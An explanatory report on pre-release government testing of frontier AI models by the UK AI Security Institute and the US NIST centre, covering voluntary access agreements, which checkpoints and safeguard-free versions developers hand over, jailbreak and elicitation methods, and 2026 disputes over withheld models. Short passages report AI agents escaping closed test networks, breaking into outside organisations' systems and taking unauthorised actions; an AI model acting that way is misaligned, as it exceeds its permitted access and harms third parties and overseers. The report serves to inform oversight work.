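# Developer control over model versions and engineering support in government pre-release testing

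## How government testing before release works

In pre-release testing, outsiders examine an AI model before its developer releases it to customers. Official reports usually call this pre-deployment testing. Two government bodies, one in Britain and one in the United States, test the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their researchers examine whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. They also test how much it can do without human direction and how easily users can get around the developer's built-in protections.

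Nearly all government testing before release rests on voluntary agreements, which is unusual for an inspection. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, contrasted this with car testing, in which US government researchers crash vehicles into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. An AI developer chooses whether government testers see its model and negotiates the terms.

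### The two bodies

The British effort started first. In April 2023 the government set up a task force modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit, and that November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan put the total at over 30 models. That figure covers tests before and after release, so the pre-release count is presumably much smaller.

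The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, at about the same time as the British one. In June 2025, NIST (2025) presented Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described as "recently renamed". The new name matches the wording of an executive order, mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

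The US centre gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, implying a UK budget of about $80 million. TIME had earlier reported £100 million in public funding for the UK institute and a ratio of around ten to one. The US centre has also lacked steady leadership. Its director lost the job in April 2026, within days of getting it. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

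Neither body can compel a company to submit a model or stop it from releasing one. The British government said at the start that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. In October 2025, an MP asked what effect mandatory pre-release testing would have on risks to the public. Narayan replied that the institute tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers".

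The US centre has a similar position. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its mix of duties is unusual for a tester, because the same page also lists serving as industry's main point of contact in the government and representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

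Although the testing bodies are weak, the US government has found ways outside the centre's testing agreements to keep a model from users. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Two proposals from June 2026 would change this. OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the US centre before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article notes that OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, because compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by statute.

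### What the companies have agreed to

In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street and got each to agree that his task force could test new models before release. A few weeks later he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". TIME reported that officials had negotiated that wording with the companies, but not the technical details. "Early" could mean a day or three months before release, and "priority" access did not have to come before release. The wording also did not settle whether the government would hold the model itself or only connect to it on the company's computers. That question strained relations until the government dropped its request for the model.

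The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 expanded the group of companies and governments involved in testing. Pinsent Masons lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as the companies that joined a testing arrangement with ten countries and the European Union. Under the arrangement, governments were expected to test models both before and after deployment, and they agreed to build their own capacity to do so. Neither China, which signed the summit's general declaration, nor Elon Musk's company xAI is on the list for testing.

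The US institute made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements set up a framework for access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", in NIST's words, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. That phrase specifies when access happens but little else. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

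Three of those developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed agreements with the centre in 2026, which it announced on 5 May in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan; MeriTalk identifies those partnerships as the 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

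The announcement summarizes the agreements without reproducing them, and it gives no minimum period of access. It says that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they sometimes do not. It does not specify whether the developer chooses in each case or is bound by the contract.

A month later, President Trump added a second route with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. NIST has only a consulting role. Developers may then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release the model to other trusted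 partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer two days and stay within the order's terms. Under one clause, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order is public, but the testing framework is not. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the text, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) adds that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and that the NSA director both sets the standard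 and judges who meets it, with nobody outside in a position to catch errors.

### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote around the end of its first year, describes the institute's testing procedure. The institute and the US centre have tested models jointly, so the outline probably applies to both, though the US centre may differ in the details. Suppose a developer with a standing agreement plans to release a new model on 1 July.

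Testers start work before they have the model. They choose which risks to examine and which tests to run, and they write, review and approve a plan that includes a draft of the report. The institute compares this to preregistration in science. Testers plan early because time is short once the model arrives. They also collect baselines, which are the scores of existing models or of human experts and novices on the same tasks, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret on its own.

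Many of the tests are benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US centre, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported that Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models, which answered about half the questions correctly, with the best near 67%. Scale does not publish the questions because models learn tests that circulate widely, which inflates their scores.

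The developer then decides whether to supply the model, which version to supply, which safeguards to turn off, how long to provide access, and how much technical help to give. A developer that declines to supply the model faces no penalty from either body.

Testers usually get API access, which means they send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, much as a paying customer's software does. The alternative is to hold the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it without the developer.

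The version tested matters because a model changes as training continues. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model at one point in training, and a model sold under one name may have had many. If a developer gives testers a checkpoint and then trains the model for three more weeks, customers will get a version the testers never saw. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on such earlier "proxy" models, which would give it more time, but it acknowledges that how similar a proxy must be to the final product is an open scientific question.

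Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers for harmful content, may block the exchange. Account monitoring may flag the user after the tenth such question. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, such as a request presented as a scene in a novel.

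These safeguards make it harder for a tester to measure how much the model could help with the bacterium. The institute therefore asks for a version without safeguards, which either does not refuse or runs with its filters off. Developers call the kind that does not refuse "helpful-only". The institute also asks for the version that customers will use and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off. Testers use the safeguard-free version to measure what the model can do, and the customer version to find out how much of that a determined user could access.

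After the handover, the testers make trial runs and refine their prompting, tooling and tuning to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A model that fails to find a flaw in a program at the first attempt may find it once it can run the code and try ten times. The software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it is called scaffolding. Testers may also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on a particular kind of task. To avoid inflating the model's scores, the institute keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from those it will score.

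Here the testers choose the methods, but some methods depend on the developer's cooperation. Testers need the developer's permission to fine-tune a model over an API or to read its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer and that developers often hide from users. Reading it may show whether a model got a chemistry question wrong because it lacked the knowledge or because it never seriously tried to answer. The institute also wants regular technical discussions with the company's evaluation staff, who know which prompts and tools suit the model and have internal results for comparison. The institute says it still has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to the most that a motivated user could get out of a model.

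The full runs follow, in up to three tiers:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks, some work by experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full probing by experts, possibly studies with human subjects | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. In the elevated tier, experts may spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model, and researchers may measure uplift, which is how much better people do on a task with the model than with, say, an internet search. A test that went through all three tiers would take a month or more. The institute called the scheme a work in progress and an ideal. The testers decide when to escalate, but the developer sets the testing window, which runs from the day the testers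 receive the model until its release or the end of their access. If the model arrives on 16 June for release on 1 July, the window is fifteen days, which is barely enough time for the elevated tier.

The testers then send their findings to the developer, ideally before release, so that it can fix weak safeguards. The testers decide how much of their method to reveal, and the AI Security Institute has not wanted to reveal all of its own. In the US, experts from other agencies also give feedback through a task force that the centre convenes. The developer then decides whether to delay the release, change the safeguards or go ahead on 1 July as planned.

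The last step is publication. The developer normally issues a system card with the model, describing its tests and safeguards, and may mention there that a government body took part, as OpenAI did for o1 and Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers can also publish their own report, as the two bodies did after they found in a joint test that users could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards on a version of Claude. Often they do not publish one. TIME reported that the UK institute cites security and intellectual property as its reasons. The US centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, although that month it released NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment.

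## Whether a model is handed over at all

In the UK government's press release on the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would test models together "before and after they are released". Five months later, three of the largest companies had yet to take part in pre-release testing.

Politico, citing four unnamed people close to the matter, reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had let the UK institute test them first. Anthropic had released a batch of models in March, also without prior testing by the institute. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing "is a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and that the company was working with the institute on how it might work.

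Clark's practical objection was reasonable at the time, because the companies had agreed to the principle before anyone had settled the technical details. It became somewhat weaker within the year, when Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the institute a model before launch.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, had a different objection, which engineering could not resolve. He told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American institute. If Clegg was right, British testers should rely on the American institute's findings. Meta could have avoided much of the duplication by giving both institutes the same access at the same time.

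Google had done better than its competitors by giving the institute Gemini Ultra for an early test, but nobody reported the test until TIME did in January 2025. Other tests may also have gone unreported. When the institute published its first results in 2024, it declined to name the models or companies it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Outsiders therefore cannot fully establish which models the institute had access to and which it did not.

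### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its name for a system card, 22 days later. On 28 April it added details of its safety evaluations and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. On 29 August, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international promise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether government agencies had taken part in the testing.

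Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. They promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders, such as government institutes, were involved in testing.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said that safety checks by the UK institute and other outside testers were part of how the company develops its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". When TIME asked about the timing, Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, although most readers would take the spokesperson's statement to mean that the institute had tested the model before its release.

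That delay probably did not breach the text of the commitments, which mention outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and list companies' "home governments" among the possible evaluators. Google's home government is that of the United States. The company did not say for months who had tested the model, which is harder to reconcile with the promise to explain outside involvement.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model was an "experimental" release and that the model card would come with the production launch. Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. The definition matters to testers because, under Google's usage, a company could hand over a model that millions of people are already using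 and still call the test pre-deployment.

The letter's signatories also asked Google to name the government bodies that test each model and to give the exact dates. The British government could have required this. Peter Kyle had promised during the 2024 election campaign to "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. He was technology secretary by the time of the letter, but no such law existed. TIME noted reports from February 2025 that the government had delayed AI regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration.

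### The June 2026 export controls

Most of the 2026 record concerns Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had released three by September, and press reports often mix them up.

| Model | Release | UK institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | Published test results within six days of the announcement |
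| Mythos 5 | June 2026, under changing US restrictions | Had access by August; the start date is unclear |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, to selected US organisations | None before release |

IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April, when Mythos Preview came out. This mistake makes the institute's early access to Mythos Preview look like evidence of early access to Mythos 5. Stan (2026) understated the institute's access in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, writing that Anthropic had not shared "its Mythos model" with the institute, which was true only of Mythos 5.1.

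Voluntary access worked quickly for Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use it to repair flaws in their own systems. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, observed that few governments responded as quickly as Britain's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

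Two American decisions in June then changed the position of testers outside the United States. The first was the executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary early look at models for the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview before the preview". The order allows foreign testers access, but puts them after the US government. If a developer gives the US government its full 30 days and releases the model soon afterwards, British testers may get very little time. After lobbying, the administration reportedly cut the period to 30 days from 90, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

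The second decision was compulsory. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded relative that the company had launched three days earlier. The export control directive applied to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. On its face it covered every British tester in London, as well as any foreigner working for an American testing organisation. Anthropic found it so hard to block only foreign nationals that it cut off all users the next day.

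The administration backed down in stages. On 26 June Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. Lutnick lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it was working with the government to give international partners access to Mythos 5.

RUSI traces the directive to a disagreement over a perceived jailbreak and to broader national security concerns. IT Pro reported that Anthropic ended the dispute by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government expanded early access. The US government therefore gained more access, while foreign testers learned that they could suddenly lose theirs. Chatham House argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes "weakens the evidence base" that countries would need in a shared emergency.

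### The July halt to external cyber evaluations

Anthropic disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks from 23 July. It had found that Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed, and had broken into outside organisations' systems. IT Pro named the testing firm Irregular as the source of the "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

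This halt was also a company's decision, but the company had a much better reason than in the earlier cases. A test of hacking ability needs a network that the model cannot leave. If the tester's network has a hole, running more tests puts strangers at risk. But the halt also interrupted outside scrutiny just when there was new evidence that the models needed it.

It is not clear whether the halt applied to the UK institute. In August the institute published findings on unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents, including Mythos 5, but it could have run those tests before 23 July.

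### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times then reported that the company had given the model to comparable American organisations before launch but not to the UK institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee later that month. He stressed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and wrote that its "trusted relationships" let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

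The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's launch announcement also said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as Mint reported. Anthropic had not publicly explained who made this rule or why. Bloomberg's report that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation, cited in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, is therefore slightly too strong.

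The institute had published its findings on Mythos 5 only weeks before Anthropic excluded it. That timing is a reason to suspect retaliation but does not establish it, and most of the other evidence points against it. Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had published no such findings about Anthropic's agents. The institute's August findings also covered OpenAI, which still provided Astra before its launch on 3 September. British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. The July halt does not explain the exclusion well either, since a general worry about external testing would have led Anthropic to withhold the model from American testers too.

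The rival explanation is a request from the White House. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* attributes Politico's report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. "They're American companies", the official said, and this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

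This explanation is incomplete because none of these accounts gives the date of the request. If the White House made it after 1 September, it cannot have caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests that the policy was older, and Anthropic's announcement also mentioned coordinating with the US government to widen access. Yet the UK institute had tested Astra before its release. That could still fit an older policy if US agencies had tested Astra first and then let OpenAI share it, but this is a guess. A request from Washington is still the most likely reason for the exclusion, though no published document proves it.

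It is also unclear how many other models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. He counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company had confirmed it. The models were already out when Politico's story appeared, so the institute could presumably use them as a customer would. If it lost anything, it was early access and the special versions that testers need.

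### Was Mythos 5.1 the first exclusion?

The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a company had kept from the UK institute before launch. IT Pro said more narrowly that this was the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

Both claims are wrong as worded. Anthropic released its March 2024 models without the institute having tested them, and Clark discussed the problem on the record. By Google's own account, the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, which also contradicts the broader claim.

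IT Pro's claim might hold if it covered only the period since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institute tested before launch, but it would still be hard to check without a public list of tests. The Mythos 5.1 case does seem new, because the company had a working relationship with the institute and gave the model to the institute's American counterparts, but not to anyone outside the United States. In the earlier cases, companies had not yet arranged a test or had left it until after launch.

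### Which cause applies to which case

A developer may withhold a model by its own choice, at its government's request or order, or for security reasons after an incident. These cases overlap, since a company that complies with a request is also making a choice, but they call for different remedies.

| Case | Cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic models, spring 2024 | Developer's choice | On-record remarks from Anthropic and Meta; unnamed sources for OpenAI |
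| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Developer's choice | Google confirmed the timing but gave no reason for it |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Government order | Lutnick's letter |
| External cyber evaluations, from 23 July 2026 | Security after incidents | Anthropic's own disclosure |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Probably government request | US-only access and later reports of the request; no date for it |
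| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | Government request, if the companies withheld them | A British official confirmed the request, but neither company confirmed withholding |

Many critics of the September exclusion wanted testing to be compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should require independent testing. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had already asked ministers on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), was a response to the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked an outside company.

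A British law could have made a government test a condition of launching Gemini 2.5 Pro in Britain. Such a law would have had much less effect on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain and the government had no launch to block. If Britain ordered an American company to hand over a model and the United States ordered it not to, the company would almost certainly obey the United States.

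The EU's experience fits this, though the comparison is imperfect. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Office has statutory powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. The EU still had to negotiate for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, and it lost that access days later under the export directive. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September and had no access to Mythos 5.1. Because ENISA lacks the AI Office's powers, this does not show that compulsion fails, but it does show that a foreign government's legal powers may do little to secure access once the US government objects.

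Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change expected more exclusions, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the UK testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought Americans would lose out as well, since the UK institute has more overall capacity than the US centre. If he is right, an American-first rule gives the smaller tester access first and may keep the larger one out until it is too late to fix any problems it finds.

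To get a model that a developer has withheld after an incident, testers would have to show that it cannot escape from their test network. A new law or a diplomatic agreement would not help much.

### The October reversal and what followed

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, announced that the UK had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change. "Retain" was a careful word, since ministers had never confirmed losing access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

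Narayan's announcement was weak evidence that the access had returned, because the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

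The evidence is better for OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released it in November and said that the institute had tested a version of it before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. On 1 December, the institute published results showing that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that the institute planned to run the test on other companies' models too.

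There is no comparable evidence yet for Anthropic. The Next Web suggested in September that the company's next frontier launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy. Opus 5.5 came three weeks after Mythos 5.1, but the reported White House request makes it a poor test of Anthropic's own intentions. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, reported on 1 December that Anthropic had postponed its next model on safety grounds. If that single report is right, the October arrangement has not yet been tested on its hardest case, a new Anthropic model with cyber capabilities that worry Washington.

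Even a fully reliable arrangement would miss some models. The AI Security Institute (2026) warned about companies' internal use of models in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, companies increasingly use their most powerful models in their own laboratories for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A test two weeks before launch could therefore come months after a company started using the model. A promise of access "before release" would not cover a model that is never released.

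The institute told Burnham that it would soon propose industry standards for monitoring advanced models and for making automated AI research more transparent. Those standards would also be voluntary. Burnham wants an international agreement that includes independent verification of AI development when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

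## Which version of the model is tested

A developer that agrees to a test before release chooses which version of the model to hand over. This version may be an unfinished checkpoint. Even if the weights stay the same, the developer can later change the instructions, filters and tools used with the model.

OpenAI cautioned in its *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, that a model's performance in production may vary with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. It also listed a near-final checkpoint among the versions it had tested.

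### What can change after a test

| Change | Measured capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Often rises, but can fall | Trained refusals can get stronger or weaker |
| New system prompt | Can change how well the model uses its tools | Can loosen or tighten what the model agrees to do |
| Changed filters | The model's ability stays the same, but more or fewer answers reach the user | Can get stronger or weaker overnight |
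| New tools | Often rises | Attackers get new ways in, such as instructions hidden in a web page |
| Larger reasoning budget | Often rises | Hard to predict |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a policy in the system prompt that determines which risky actions need the user's confirmation when GPT-5.5 operates a computer. OpenAI can update this policy rapidly when it finds a problem, and customers who build on the API can write their own. A test of the default policy therefore reveals little about how the model behaves under a customer's looser policy.

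Giving a model new tools can raise its scores a lot. When the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology questions in 2024, the model did significantly worse than human experts in all categories but one. With access to bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, according to the institute's joint report with UK AISI.

A model's reasoning budget limits how many tokens, or short pieces of words, it can process and produce while it works on a problem. The UK institute has six hacking tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, and with no retraining, the model also solved the sixth on every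 attempt.

OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but applies more computing power in parallel. The company generally treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computing power could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, though it may well be right.

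Capability findings are more likely than safeguard findings to remain valid after these changes. If the tested version could break into a server, the released version very probably can too, and may be better at it, so an old capability score is a rough minimum. The developer may have fixed or introduced safeguard weaknesses since the test, so an old safeguard result can understate or overstate the released version's protection.

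### The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI published their joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, but it is hard to tell from the report exactly which model they tested. In the section on evaluated models, they said they tested the version in Anthropic's public API, "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022". In the disclaimer, they said they had assessed "a pre-deployment version" and that an updated version might give different findings. They also gave two release dates, 10 October and 22 October. The second matches the date in the API name, so the first is probably a mistake.

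The institutes may have tested the finished model shortly before its launch. "Pre-deployment" would then describe when they tested it, and the disclaimer would refer to later updates. Or they may have tested an earlier checkpoint and used the public name as a label. The first seems more likely, because the institutes mentioned no faults or missing parts in this model but did mention some in their report on o1 a month later.

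Testers who use a model over an API cannot inspect the weights to check which version they are testing, so they largely depend on the developer's word. After launch, they could rerun some of their tests on the public version and compare the scores. This would take little effort, but it would reveal only differences large enough to change the scores.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) were much more explicit in their December 2024 report on o1. They had tested an "early version" that lacked some of the mitigations OpenAI planned for the public release and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. After running the full set of tests, they found that some problems remained, so they made more fixes and repeated the full set. For Sonnet, they had described only one full run. Dealing with the early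 version's problems took up some of their limited time with the model.

The institutes warned that a version of o1 better optimised for tool use "might exhibit better performance on many evaluations", and they made no claims about other versions. Yet in the section on evaluated models, they again identified the model they tested by its public release, as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024". A reader who skipped the page on limitations could easily mistake the scores for those of the finished product.

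US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concluded that o1 performed largely on par with the reference models, except that it solved three extra cryptography challenges.

| Test | Early version of o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
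| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

The reference models were all public releases, so the institutes were comparing an unfinished model with finished ones. The faulty tool calls could partly explain the gap in software engineering, since those tasks require the model to use tools. But the hacking challenges also require tools, and o1 outperformed the reference models on those. The published results are not enough to separate the model's ability from the checkpoint's faults.

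The summary and the technical report also give different scores for o1 on one set of UK hacking tasks. The summary lists 36%, below the best reference model's 46%, while the technical report lists 46% for both.

The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the launch on 5 December and published them on 18 December. By then anyone with an account could use the finished o1, but the findings still described its predecessor.

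OpenAI seems to have had the same problem with its own tests. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon wrote that the company had run its preparedness evaluations, which look for dangerous capabilities, on "an earlier checkpoint that does not follow instructions as well", and that the released model was better. He said these evaluations are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off what it can do.

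That explanation makes the mismatch worse, because testing a weaker checkpoint can't rule out dangers in a more capable release. Roon was one employee posting informally, and he was discussing OpenAI's tests, not the governments'. The institutes described similar faults, so they may have had the same checkpoint, but nobody has confirmed this.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026

When the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it had a rare chance to compare two checkpoints of one model. It used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step network attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

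UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts in April. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that precede the industrial ones.

The institute then received a newer checkpoint. In May it reported that this checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities".

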